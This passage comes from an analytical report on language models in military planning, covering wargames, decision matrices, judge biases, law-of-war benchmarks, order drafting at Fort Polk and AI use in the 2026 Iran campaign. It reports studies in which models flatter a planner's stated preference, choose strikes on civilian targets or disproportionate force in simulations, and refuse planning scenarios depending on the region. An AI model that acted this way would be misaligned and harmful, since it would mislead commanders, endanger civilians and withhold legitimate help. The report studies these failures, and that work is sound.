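None of these experiments tested a planning aid. No staff used the models' moves to revise a plan, and nobody measured whether a plan improved. Escalation also measures only part of a player's performance. A government that gave up the island at once could show little escalation while failing to defend it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which studied one small model over 14 simulated days, lists as a limitation that it couldn't assess whether the nations achieved their other objectives.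 The crisis studies do show that a model's aggressiveness can vary, so a headquarters can't measure it once and then allow for it.

### Trials at the end of 2026

The US Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis office, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools it uses to explore its own courses of action "apply equally well on the 'red' side", meaning the enemy's. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the service asked industry a year earlier for agents that could represent every entity in a game and play against each other, against people or alongside them. Niewood also suggested that personas of commanders and operators might help represent the fog of war, which the Air Force doesn't really know how to include even for its own forces.

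Niewood recognises that adversaries may think differently, and the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies on how adversaries might use AI. But if one model both writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same things in both roles. A staff could reduce this risk by using a different model for the opponent, though models from different companies may share habits. In Solopova and colleagues' study, the models agreed with each other slightly more than they did with the students.

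War colleges are at an early stage with AI in wargaming. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reports that the US Naval War College has hosted its first conference on the subject. AJP-5's wargaming annex provides for manual or computer-assisted play and doesn't mention AI. Thunderforge comes closest to the planning wargame, but its only performance figure is for mission analysis.

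In Marine Corps University's Mindgame tournament, scheduled for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, service members, government civilians and contractors will play online against an AI opponent in battles with drone swarms and carrier strike groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). The opponent, built by the company Strategy Robot, uses strategic reasoning and computational game theory. The announcement mentions a language model only for the review after each game, when players can question it about their decisions.

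The tournament will therefore provide little evidence about language models as opponents. It could show whether people learn from discussing a lost battle with a language model, if the university compares players who use the review tool with players who don't. A win for the machine would show that it plays well in Command Professional Edition, the commercial simulation the tournament uses. It would indicate how a real drone swarm would fare against a real carrier group only if the software simulates the combat accurately.

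## Comparing the options and choosing one

After the wargame, the staff compares the remaining options and recommends one, and the commander decides. A commander may agree with all of the staff's ratings and still reject the top-rated option, for example because the government has said privately that it could not bear the loss of a ship.

A language model can help compare the options by scoring them, proposing a weight for each criterion, or writing the recommendation. These tasks differ in how much of the commander's decision the model takes over.

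### The decision matrix

Many staffs compare options with a weighted decision matrix. They give each criterion a weight, *w*, so that the weights add up to 1, and give each option a score, *x*, on each criterion. An option's total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose two options for the island, separate sailings (option A) and the escorted convoy (option B), passed the five tests and were still viable after the wargame. The staff scores both from 1 to 5. A higher score is always better, so a 5 for risk means very little risk.

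| Criterion | Score for A | Score for B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Risk to the force | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Risk to civilians | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total for A** | | | **3.7** | **3.4** |
| **Total for B** | | | **3.5** | **3.6** |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.7 and wins. With the second, B wins. The staff has moved a tenth of the total weight from speed to risk to the force, but has learned nothing new about the ships, the port or the opponent. If risk to civilians keeps its weight of 0.2, the options tie when speed has a weight of 0.45 and risk to the force has 0.35.

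The judgement therefore lies in the weights, as it did earlier in the ratio of a lost ship to a two-day delay. If a model supplies the weights, it in effect determines which option is chosen, even if a person supplied every score and the commander signs the result.

A small change in the scores can also change the result. If the staff lowers A's score for risk to the force from 2 to 1, A's total under the first weights falls to 3.4 and B wins. Two careful officers could easily differ by one point, so a lead of 0.2 means little. Staffs can also count the same thing twice. If they add "surprise" as a criterion and score it mostly by how fast the ships arrive, speed gets extra weight that nobody agreed to.

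A matrix also lets high scores make up for a very low one. An option that scored 5 for speed, 5 for risk to the force and 1 for risk to civilians would total 4.2 under the first weights and beat both A and B, even if the 1 stood for shelling a crowded harbour. The staff should therefore rule out options that break legal limits before scoring the rest.

Some staffs rank the options on each criterion instead of scoring them, but then adding a weak option can change which of the others comes out ahead. With two options, first place earns 2 points and second earns 1. Under the first weights, A and B tie at 1.5. Suppose a third option is faster than B but worse than A on every criterion. With three options, the places earn 3, 2 and 1 points, so A gets 2.5 and B gets 2.0. An option that nobody should choose has broken the tie in A's favour. Models can produce weak options like this in seconds,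 so staffs should remove them before ranking.

A model can introduce bias even when it fills in a single cell. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a non-military study, found that models choosing a score from a written list tend to favour certain positions in the list. Shuffling the list a few times reduced this error for most models.

### Order, wording and agreement

Most of the research on how models compare things also comes from outside the military. Software developers often have one model judge which of two chatbot answers or summaries is better. This resembles comparing courses of action, because the model reads two texts and picks the better one, but chatbot answers and summaries are much simpler than plans.

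Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. A judge unaffected by order would pick the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was about 8 points away, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. When the order changed, the median model reversed 9% of its verdicts on easier questions and 17% on harder ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer on the harder ones. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which could have affected the results.

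Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal this bias, because the order of the options can affect the model the same way each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, yet its verdicts were 12.5 points away from an even split between positions.

A headquarters also cannot look up a model's position bias and subtract it, because the bias can differ from one test to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it mostly favoured the second position when it judged summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only a small bias in Norman and colleagues' test, but in the *BayesJudge* data it picked the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those picks were for the second position. Larger models also show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge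 Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the steadiest of four judges and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is a problem for planners because options that have survived testing and a wargame are often close. But the nearest defence evidence is more reassuring. In their nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues shuffled five escalation options on every run. Without position bias, each position would have received 20% of the choices, and the actual shares stayed between 17% and 23%. The worst case was on the arms-control questions, where Llama 4 Maverick chose the second of two options 65% of the time.

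A staff can check whether the order in which it presents the options changes the model's recommendation. Three options have only six possible orders, and a model can judge all six in a few minutes. If the recommendation depends on the order, the staff should discard it.

Wording is harder to check because there is no complete list of phrasings to try. The same survey describes an experiment in which models answered logically equivalent questions about mathematical comparisons, and words such as "more" and "less" biased their answers towards the word used. A planner who asks whether separate sailings are more dangerous may get a different answer from one who asks whether the convoy is safer. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. DeepSeek then chose nuclear threats or nuclear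 use 8 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM about 4 points more often. The other five models showed no significant change.

Models also tend to agree with the person using them, which is known as sycophancy. Training probably contributes to this, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that match their own views. Suppose the chief planner writes, "We're leaning towards the convoy. Which option do you recommend?" The model may build a good case for the convoy. The commander then sees a staff recommendation and what looks like independent support for it, when both came from the chief planner. To test for this, the staff can run the prompt twice and claim to lean towards a different option each time.

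The defence benchmarks have not isolated sycophancy. Jensen and colleagues came close by including a local official's opinion in every arms-control and proliferation prompt. But they did not test the same prompts without the opinion, so we can't tell from their results whether the models followed it.

### What models choose under legal and moral limits

Two studies test whether models respect the law of war, which places duties on commanders and states. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play national leaders in an air conflict. Each of the 90 simulations had six invented nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a nation chose three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on five kinds of military target, five kinds of civilian target (such as a hospital or a refugee camp) and five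 kinds of "dual-use" target that serve both soldiers and civilians (such as a port or power station).

Llama struck at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models struck dual-use targets far more often, about 15 to 17 times per simulation, with no significant difference between models. These strikes can be lawful, but only after someone has weighed the likely harm to civilians. Drinkall estimated the deaths from each civilian or dual-use strike using three past attacks of that kind. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Moving the conflict between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made little consistent difference.

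Each simulation had room for 252 actions, so even Llama used only about 1.4% of them on civilian targets, but a deliberate attack on a hospital is unlawful however rarely it happens. The more serious problem is that half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. A real staff shouldn't put a refugee camp on a list of targets, so the study is better evidence of whether a model would reject an unlawful option than of how often it would propose one.

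In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write their own plans. They built 136 tactical scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and added legal dilemmas such as human shields or a hospital beside a target. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which a panel of three models used to grade the plans. The main legal measure is how often plans complied when a legal constraint applied.

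Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three large open models complied between 76% and 82% of the time, and three models small enough to run on a laptop between 31% and 38.5%. Compressing the weakest of these, Llama-3.2-3B, to use less memory cut its compliance from 31% to 7.5%. This matters for headquarters that expect to lose their network connection and fall back on a small local model. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27%.

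A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how lawfully it acted. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused similarly violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. A planner could therefore lose the tool's help because of where an operation takes place.

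The grading is a weakness. All three judges were also among the models tested, where Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, GPT-5.4 Pro second and DeepSeek-V3.2 highest of the open models. The checklists leave less room for favouritism, and models using them matched human experts 89% of the time, compared with 71% when they judged freely. But that check covered only 27 scenarios, so the difference is about five scenarios.

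The best-known benchmark on strategic choices, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), has no right answers. It puts different countries into 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, producing 66,473 questions. When the only choices were force or no force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia. The difference could reflect bias or these states' past behaviour, and the benchmark can't show which. In the later nuclear benchmark, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations, at 10%, and North Korea the most, at 31%, so a country bias found on one subject may not carry over to another.

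The 2025 study also found that every model chose heavy intervention less often when the list of options included a moderate version. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because any choices the new option receives must come from the others. But a staff that places its preferred option between a timid one and a reckless one may lead the model to recommend it.

These results go out of date quickly. The researchers ran the commercial models in December 2024, when the newest included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added DeepSeek V3 but otherwise kept the same models, so its findings are older than its date suggests. Drinkall's models are nearly as old. The newest models in WARBENCH and the nuclear benchmark date from early 2026, but both also tested older ones, such as Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. None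 of the four studies included GPT-6 Astra or the other recent models tested on the mission-analysis benchmark.

Early figures can also change. In May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* cited a nuclear study, then under review, in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. The benchmark published in August puts nuclear use below 2% for every model, although DeepSeek threatened it in about 20% of its answers.

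### Whether the model should recommend

A model's recommendation would fit easily into the planning process, since staffs already recommend an option and commanders overrule them. Models also have some advantages over a tired staff. They can apply the same criteria to every option, have no career at stake in the service that proposed an option, and can write out reasons for others to check. In WARBENCH, turning on the reasoning mode of five models raised their legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. A clear recommendation may also be easier to challenge than a supposedly neutral list of advantages with a preference hidden in its wording.

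The models' consistency is less impressive in tests. On 24% of the nuclear benchmark's escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't necessarily mean restraint. A headquarters that wants consistency can have the commander fix the weight of each criterion and use a spreadsheet to calculate the totals.

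Written reasons can also hide a bad plan. In one WARBENCH scenario, rebels hold a building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a confident plan that included a section on the law and forbade tanks to fire explosive shells at the building, but also called for snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that this could set off fuel and ammunition beside the hospital. They also fault the plan for making soldiers confirm a hostile act before firing at armed fighters, some of whom are children, because the delay would get soldiers killed. That criticism is a judgement about whose risk matters more, and an officer might defend the rule.

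Models seem to agree with people more when there is a correct answer. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct verdict 96% of the time on questions with objective answers, and human preferences 85% of the time. Corrected for chance, the figures were 0.88 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. People also disagree with each other about preferences, so the second score could never be perfect. Models still give weak advice on real conflicts. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), a civilian study, found that none of six leading AI systems reached the pass mark of 50 points, although they had improved in a year.

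For now, a model is better used to set out the trade-offs, leaving the recommendation to the staff. For the island, it could report that separate sailings deliver two days sooner, add eight percentage points to the chance of losing a ship, and rank first only if speed gets more than 0.45 of the weight while risk to civilians stays at 0.2. The model could still skew the choice by leaving out a trade-off, such as the danger to fishing boats in the sea lane, so the commander should set the criteria before the model writes anything. If the commander has also set the weights, a recommendation from the model does little harm, since anyone can check the arithmetic.

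The model should also be able to reject every option. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. The relief commander might likewise want to send the first loads separately, because the islanders need food soonest, and hold the second loads for a convoy. The matrix has no column for that plan, and the staff would have to test it before anyone could choose it.

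## Writing the order

Once the commander has chosen an option, the staff has to turn it into instructions that ship crews, aircrews and port teams can act on. A language model can help with much of this work, because orders follow a fixed format and repeat a lot of material from earlier steps. But people act on an order directly, so a wrong name or time can do harm within hours.

### What an order contains

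Plans and orders look much alike, but according to *Plans and Orders*, part of an older U.S. Army field manual, nobody carries out a plan until the commander says so, usually when specified conditions arise. *Combat Orders*, from another older Army manual, adds that a plan can also become an order at a set time. For the island, the headquarters might issue the convoy plan on Monday so that crews can start loading, and turn it into an order when the government gives permission to sail.

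A full order traditionally has five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What it covers | In the island operation |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The opponent, friendly forces and conditions | The opponent has missile-armed patrol boats |
| Mission | Who, what, when, where and why | Deliver 12,000 tonnes within ten days to keep the islanders fed |
| Execution | The commander's intent, the concept, and each unit's tasks, timings and boundaries | The escorts meet the convoy at a named point at 06:00 |
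| Sustainment | Fuel, supplies, repairs and medical care | The escorts refuel after the second crossing |
| Command and signal | Who commands, from where, and how units communicate | Another captain takes over if the convoy commander loses contact |

Different specialists write the annexes, which hold the detail on intelligence, communications, medical care and other fields. A complicated NATO operation may also need support plans, which other commanders write to be consistent with the main plan. Under NATO doctrine, approving the main plan automatically approves the support plans. An officer who approves the main plan without reading the support plans could therefore put a faulty fuel plan into effect.

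The parts of an order can each look correct and still contradict each other. The U.S. Army's *Orders and Reports* requires one time zone throughout an order and its annexes, and "Z" time (Greenwich time) for operations that cross several zones. Suppose the shipping annex says a convoy will meet its escorts at 06:00 local time, but the escort annex says 06:00 Z, which is three hours later. If the convoy keeps sailing at 16 knots, it will be 48 nautical miles past the meeting point when the escorts arrive. The manual also has writers identify the mathematical model of the earth used for their maps, because nations use different models and the same coordinates can mark places hundreds of metres apart.

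Boundaries cause similar trouble. If two escort groups' instructions put the line between their patrol areas in different places, both groups or neither may patrol the strip of sea in between. The number of possible contradictions also grows faster than the number of annexes, since five annexes make 10 pairs to compare and 20 make 190.

### The rotation at Fort Polk

Three captains on the staff of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade wrote for the Modern War Institute about using AI tools to write orders at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where brigades fight a practised opposing force. Using a tool that extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order, the staff sent the battalions a complete warning order within an hour.

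Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, covering the terrain, routes, objectives and transitions in sequence. The intelligence and fire support officers added details from their own fields, and software transcribed the discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order in the army's format.

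Officers had already worked out the options by hand, so the tool didn't supply the plan. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, might change his mind if models handled three-dimensional space better, but the captains would still have officers work out the options.

Tools also drafted timelines and synchronisation tables, which show who does what and when. Staffs normally spend a lot of effort keeping these products consistent, since one change to the plan affects many of them. The brigade finished each of three orders in about 23 hours and still left its battalions two-thirds of the available time, so each operation must have started at least 69 hours after planning began.

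The 30-minute figure does not include the time between the first draft and the finished order. If the order that began as a spoken walk-through also took 23 hours, that time was about ten hours. The captains don't say how the staff used those hours, but the staff must have spent some of them checking and revising.

Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, transcribes a press briefing by Bell on an April 2026 rotation, apparently the same one. Bell said the warning order took under half an hour, while the captains say it took an hour. He also said the order for the defence was ready 72 hours early. A brigade there normally publishes it around when the opposing force sends out its scouts. His battalions had time to build every planned obstacle, rehearse and then add more obstacles, and the defence held.

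It is unclear how much of this was due to the AI tools. These are one tactical unit's reports on its own performance, and no similar brigade planned the same defence without the tools for comparison. One of the captains was the brigade's innovation officer, and Bell had spent the year before he took command researching AI and autonomous weapons, so neither account is from a neutral observer. The captains say they were much faster than most brigades but give no figures for the others. The brigade also brought more than 500 drones, and the opposing force never found its command posts. Both probably helped the defence.

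The table lists the kinds of error the captains found in the tools' output, with a possible result of each and a simple check that software could make.

| Error found | Possible result | Possible automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit names | A task goes to the wrong unit | Compare each name with the list of units taking part |
| Inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate their movement) | A unit stops too early or goes too far | Compare the sequence of lines with their coordinates |
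| Invented control measures (boundaries, points and other markings that coordinate units) | Units look for a place that doesn't exist | Compare each name with the original order and the staff's map |
| Travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes | Units miss each other, or fire on their own side | Recalculate the time from distance and speed |

Section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything the tools wrote before treating it as correct. But the captains could list only the errors that someone had noticed. They don't say how many there were, or how often officers make the same mistakes when they write an order by hand.

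### From a brigade to a joint headquarters

A plans officer can describe a brigade's defence in 20 minutes because one person can know nearly all of it. Probably nobody in a joint headquarters could do the same for an operation with ports, aircraft, minehunters and several governments' restrictions. The method could still work annex by annex, with the logistics chief dictating one and the communications chief another. Someone would then have to make the annexes consistent, which is harder than putting one officer's account into the right format.

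Joint staffs also spend time waiting for other people's decisions. NATO staffs can begin the operation plan once they have submitted their concept of operations, but can't finish it until the higher commander approves the concept. They may also have to wait for nations to say which forces they will provide and which rules on the use of force they accept. Faster drafting doesn't shorten these waits, but it helps more when a decision changes the plan. If a nation withdraws an escort, for example, a tool could draft changes to every affected annex within the hour.

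*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College that tested a model at a higher level of command than a brigade. In it, 61 students played the staff of an infantry division, while the model produced the updates and guidance they would have received from the corps above them. One officer, who was not a specialist in targeting or intelligence collection, ran the corps cell. The cell's summaries averaged 20 pages with the model, but had rarely exceeded three in earlier years.

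The article presents the extra length as depth, but it reports no measure of quality and warns that relying too much on models could yield "voluminous but shallow products". At two minutes a page, a 20-page summary also takes 34 minutes longer to read than a three-page one, or nearly 35 extra hours in total if all 61 students read it. The organisers also fed the model's summaries back into it as reference material, so an enemy unit the model invented on day one could have become background information by day three.

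### How many errors get through

Suppose an order contains 400 facts that someone could check, such as names, times, positions and radio frequencies, and that a model gets 1% of them wrong. The draft then contains four errors on average. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, each fact has a 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 chance of being wrong in the order that goes out. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is

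1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

So about a third of such orders would go out with a mistake, even though the reviewers had done well. These rates are invented, and the result is an argument against using models only if people do better. If officers writing without a model got 2% of the facts wrong and had the same reviewers, 55% of their orders would go out with a mistake.

A joint order with its annexes might contain 4,000 such facts. At the original rates, the chance of at least one remaining error rises to 98%. To bring it back to 33%, reviewers would have to catch 99% of errors.

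Real errors aren't independent. An incorrect speed for one ship, for instance, makes a dozen timings wrong. For the same average number of errors per order, this clustering leaves more orders with no errors but puts more errors in the faulty ones.

The most effective remedy is probably to stop the model from writing facts that a database already holds. Software can copy ships' names, positions and frequencies into the order, and the model can write the sentences around them. If 300 of the 400 facts come from a database and are correct, the chance of a remaining error falls from 33% to about 10%. The captains at the Modern War Institute similarly want every brigade to have a "single source of truth" and version control before it adopts AI. However, a wrong entry in the database will appear in every annex, so comparing the annexes will not reveal it.

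Automatic checks reduce the risk further. If they catch half the errors in the other 100 facts before reviewers read the draft, the chance falls to about 5%. These checks find contradictions and impossible values, but not a time that is plausible but wrong. Software should also compare each new version with the last. A model told to delay the convoy by six hours may also reword a restraint elsewhere on the page, and a reviewer who looks only at the timings won't notice.

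The captains also recommend naming a checker for each kind of product. Otherwise, five officers may each assume that somebody else has checked the radio frequencies. The checker also needs enough time. At 30 seconds each, 400 facts take three hours and 20 minutes to check, or 40 minutes if five section chiefs divide them. Checking 4,000 facts takes more than 33 hours in total. The 90% catch rate also depends on people remaining suspicious of well-written text.

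These figures don't count omissions, which far outnumbered false statements in the mission-analysis benchmark. A reader can check every fact in a draft order without noticing that a task is missing, so the checker should also go through the higher headquarters' order and confirm that each of its tasks appears in the draft.

### Drafting as a way of understanding

Writing the order may help a staff understand its plan. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that laborious planning forced planners to dwell on complex issues, and that faster planning with AI could leave them too little time for judgement. An officer who writes the port annex without a model has to assign each ship a berth and an hour, and may discover that the convoy needs four berths when the port has one. A model could write "ships will unload on arrival" without anyone having to think about berths.

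The captains reply that the time they saved on text became "cognitive time", which the commander and staff could spend understanding the problem and deciding. They add that the usual method has a drawback too, because the commander's intent can get lost when somebody writes down what the planner says, interprets it and converts it into the required format. According to Wright's transcript, Bell's staff spent a little over four hours wargaming on average, which fits the captains' account. But Bell didn't say how long wargaming had taken before the staff had the tools.

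The spoken walk-through doesn't really test the objection, because the plans officer still composed the plan. He had to put it in order aloud, in front of colleagues who could interrupt, which may expose gaps better than typing alone. The tool took over the formatting, which teaches most officers little about a defence. More understanding is at risk when a model writes a whole annex from the main order, because no specialist has worked through the details.

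A headquarters may also use the time it saves to produce more text. *Combat Orders* asks for simple, direct orders and notes that a unit's standing procedures can greatly shorten them. If a model makes every annex longer, subordinates will need more time to read the order, even if headquarters wrote it faster.

A fair test would give two staffs the same plan. One would write the order without a model, and the other would edit a model's draft. The organisers would then announce that the port's crane had broken. If writing builds understanding, the first staff should find the affected parts of its plan sooner. The Fort Polk accounts contain no such comparison. In the meantime, a commander can ask the officer responsible for each annex to explain it without looking at the document.

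Bell's soldiers did their first live-fire runs without digital systems and got the systems back for later ones. Units "still have to be able to fight without" the technology, he said in DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026). A planning staff could likewise preserve the skill by writing its first practice order by hand, which would also prepare it for losing its network connection.

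## Tracking execution and changing the plan

After the order goes out, the staff compares events with the plan. When a ship breaks down or the opponent tries something new, the commander has to hear about it while there is still time to act.

### Estimates, assessment and decision points

Every staff section updates its running estimate during the operation. For the island, the J4 estimate covers cargo, fuel and cranes, and the J2 estimate covers the patrol boats. An estimate should end in a conclusion, because the commander needs to know whether the ships can leave on time, not only that the port has unloaded 3,000 tonnes. Richards and Arrington call the running estimate the basic unit of staff work, and would start there when looking for uses of AI.

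In operation assessment, the staff uses these estimates to judge whether the operation is achieving its purpose, and recommends changes. US doctrine separates measures of performance, which track the force's own activity (such as tonnes unloaded), from measures of effectiveness, which track the situation the force is trying to change (such as the share of islanders with enough to eat). If the island's lorries have no fuel, the tonnage figure can be high while people go hungry, because the 6,000 tonnes unloaded are still in the harbour sheds.

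Staffs can prepare for some changes in advance. A branch is an alternative built into the plan in case circumstances change during the operation, such as landing supplies on a beach if mines close the main port. A sequel is a later operation that depends on how the current one ends, such as a regular supply run if the opponent still threatens the sea lane on day ten. A decision point marks when the commander should choose. The one from the wargame comes at hour 120 if the channel to the port is still closed.

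### How an agent follows a plan

An agent could do much of the routine tracking. It would collect ships' positions, port reports and messages, and note what each describes and when someone observed it. It would then merge reports of the same event, compare the result with the plan's timings and assumptions, and draft a change to the order if something no longer fits.

Ordinary software can already compare a ship's position with a timetable. A language model can also use free text. If a port officer writes, "Crane 2 down, using ship's own gear," no number in the message breaks a limit, but a model could connect the message with the assumption that each ship unloads in 24 hours and ask the port for the new rate. It can do this only if the staff wrote the assumption down. If the order records the port's capacity as a fact, the model may have nothing to compare the message with.

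Merging reports can introduce errors. If a ship and its naval headquarters both report the same 30-hour delay, an agent that counts them as separate events will show a delay of 60 hours. Reports can also arrive out of order. A port's morning report that all cranes are working could arrive after news of a later breakdown and cancel the warning. The agent therefore has to sort reports by the time of observation, but many messages give only the time of sending.

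Staff can easily mistake a lack of reports for good news. If a ship stops reporting, a status board may keep showing its last entry, "on schedule", whether the ship is keeping radio silence or sinking. A better board would show "no report for nine hours" and leave the staff to find out why.

An agent asked about progress will tend to use whatever is in the reports, which mostly cover activity, not results. Ships and ports report tonnages every day, but probably nobody sends a daily count of households with food. The staff has to choose the measure of effectiveness and arrange for someone to collect it.

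Much of the data may not reach the agent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how decision-support systems could help with two processes at the operational level: resupplying army units with ammunition, and planning daily air missions, which now takes 72 hours. The expected gains in speed are projections. CSET concluded that the main obstacle was access to data, not software. Individual units hold much of the information, often in slides or their own spreadsheets. A better language model would only partly remove this obstacle, because it can extract figures from slides only if units share them.

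### One ship is 30 hours late

Suppose the commander has chosen the escorted convoy. The four ships can unload together, and the plan has 78 hours to spare. While they are loading, one of them develops a gearbox fault and will be ready to sail 30 hours late.

The staff's two obvious options are to hold the whole convoy for 30 hours or to send three ships on time and let the fourth follow. If the first three wait for the fourth before the second trip, both options put the last cargo ashore at hour 192, two days before the deadline.

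The options differ in who bears the risk. Sending three ships gets the first 4,500 tonnes ashore 30 hours sooner, but the fourth ship must make a round trip either alone or with escorts taken from the others. Choosing between the options means weighing the islanders' hunger against the danger to a ship's crew, so the decision returns to the commander even though the deadline is safe.

| Decision | Who takes it | Does the delay reopen it? |
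|---|---|---|
| How to repair the ship | Its captain and engineers | Yes |
| New times for berths, fuel and escorts | The joint staff with the naval headquarters | Yes |
| Whether to hold the convoy or split it | The joint force commander | Yes |
| Whether to extend the deadline | The government | Not for 30 hours |
| How to respond to an approaching patrol boat | The escort's captain | No, but a split escort leaves fewer ships to respond with |

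The government would reconsider its decision if the delay grew beyond 78 hours. With a 90-hour delay, a convoy that waited for the late ship would miss the deadline. If the other ships sailed without it, the late ship would still have 750 tonnes aboard at hour 240.

An agent could update the timetable in seconds, but it could easily get one entry wrong. If the convoy waits 30 hours, almost all the times in the order move by 30 hours, but the decision point does not. The convoy needs 120 hours from its first arrival at the island to unload, fetch the second load and deliver it, so hour 120 is still the latest safe time to decide. If the agent moves the decision point to hour 150 too, the second convoy could arrive six hours after the deadline with half the supplies. A reviewer who checked that every time had moved by the same amount would approve the mistake.

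The commander could settle some of this in advance by ordering the convoy to wait out any delay under 12 hours and report anything longer. The staff could then handle short delays alone, and an agent could apply the rule. Someone would still have to notice if the reason for the rule no longer held, for example because the island was about to run out of food.

### What AI did in the Iran campaign

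The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the US calls Operation Epic Fury. Public accounts of AI in the war often treat three jobs as one. Following a plan means tracking where forces and supplies are and where they should be. Proposing targets means finding and ranking things to attack. Approving a strike means deciding that it should go ahead. A commander could personally approve every strike on a list that software had written, so a promise of human approval does not mean that people proposed the targets.

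Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the planning sequence at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The commander asks for options, and intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. The plans staff turns the result into a war plan, which the operations staff uses to write orders for aircrews. Maven can speed up several of these steps.

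The counts of targets struck are fairly consistent. Central Command reported 1,000 in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first days, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By 11 March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had put the total above 5,500, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day.

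It is much less clear how many of these targets a language model proposed. The Washington Post reported that Maven, "powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets" and ranked them, in a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day. But CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* traces the first day's targets to a list Central Command had long kept. The Post's report and the CSIS account can both be true if the software ranked targets that people had already listed, or added new ones, but neither supports the claim that a model found 1,000 targets in a day.

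Defense One, by contrast, describes Claude as an add-on that helped people use Maven's other parts and did not itself recommend targets. Cooper, who named no system, said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

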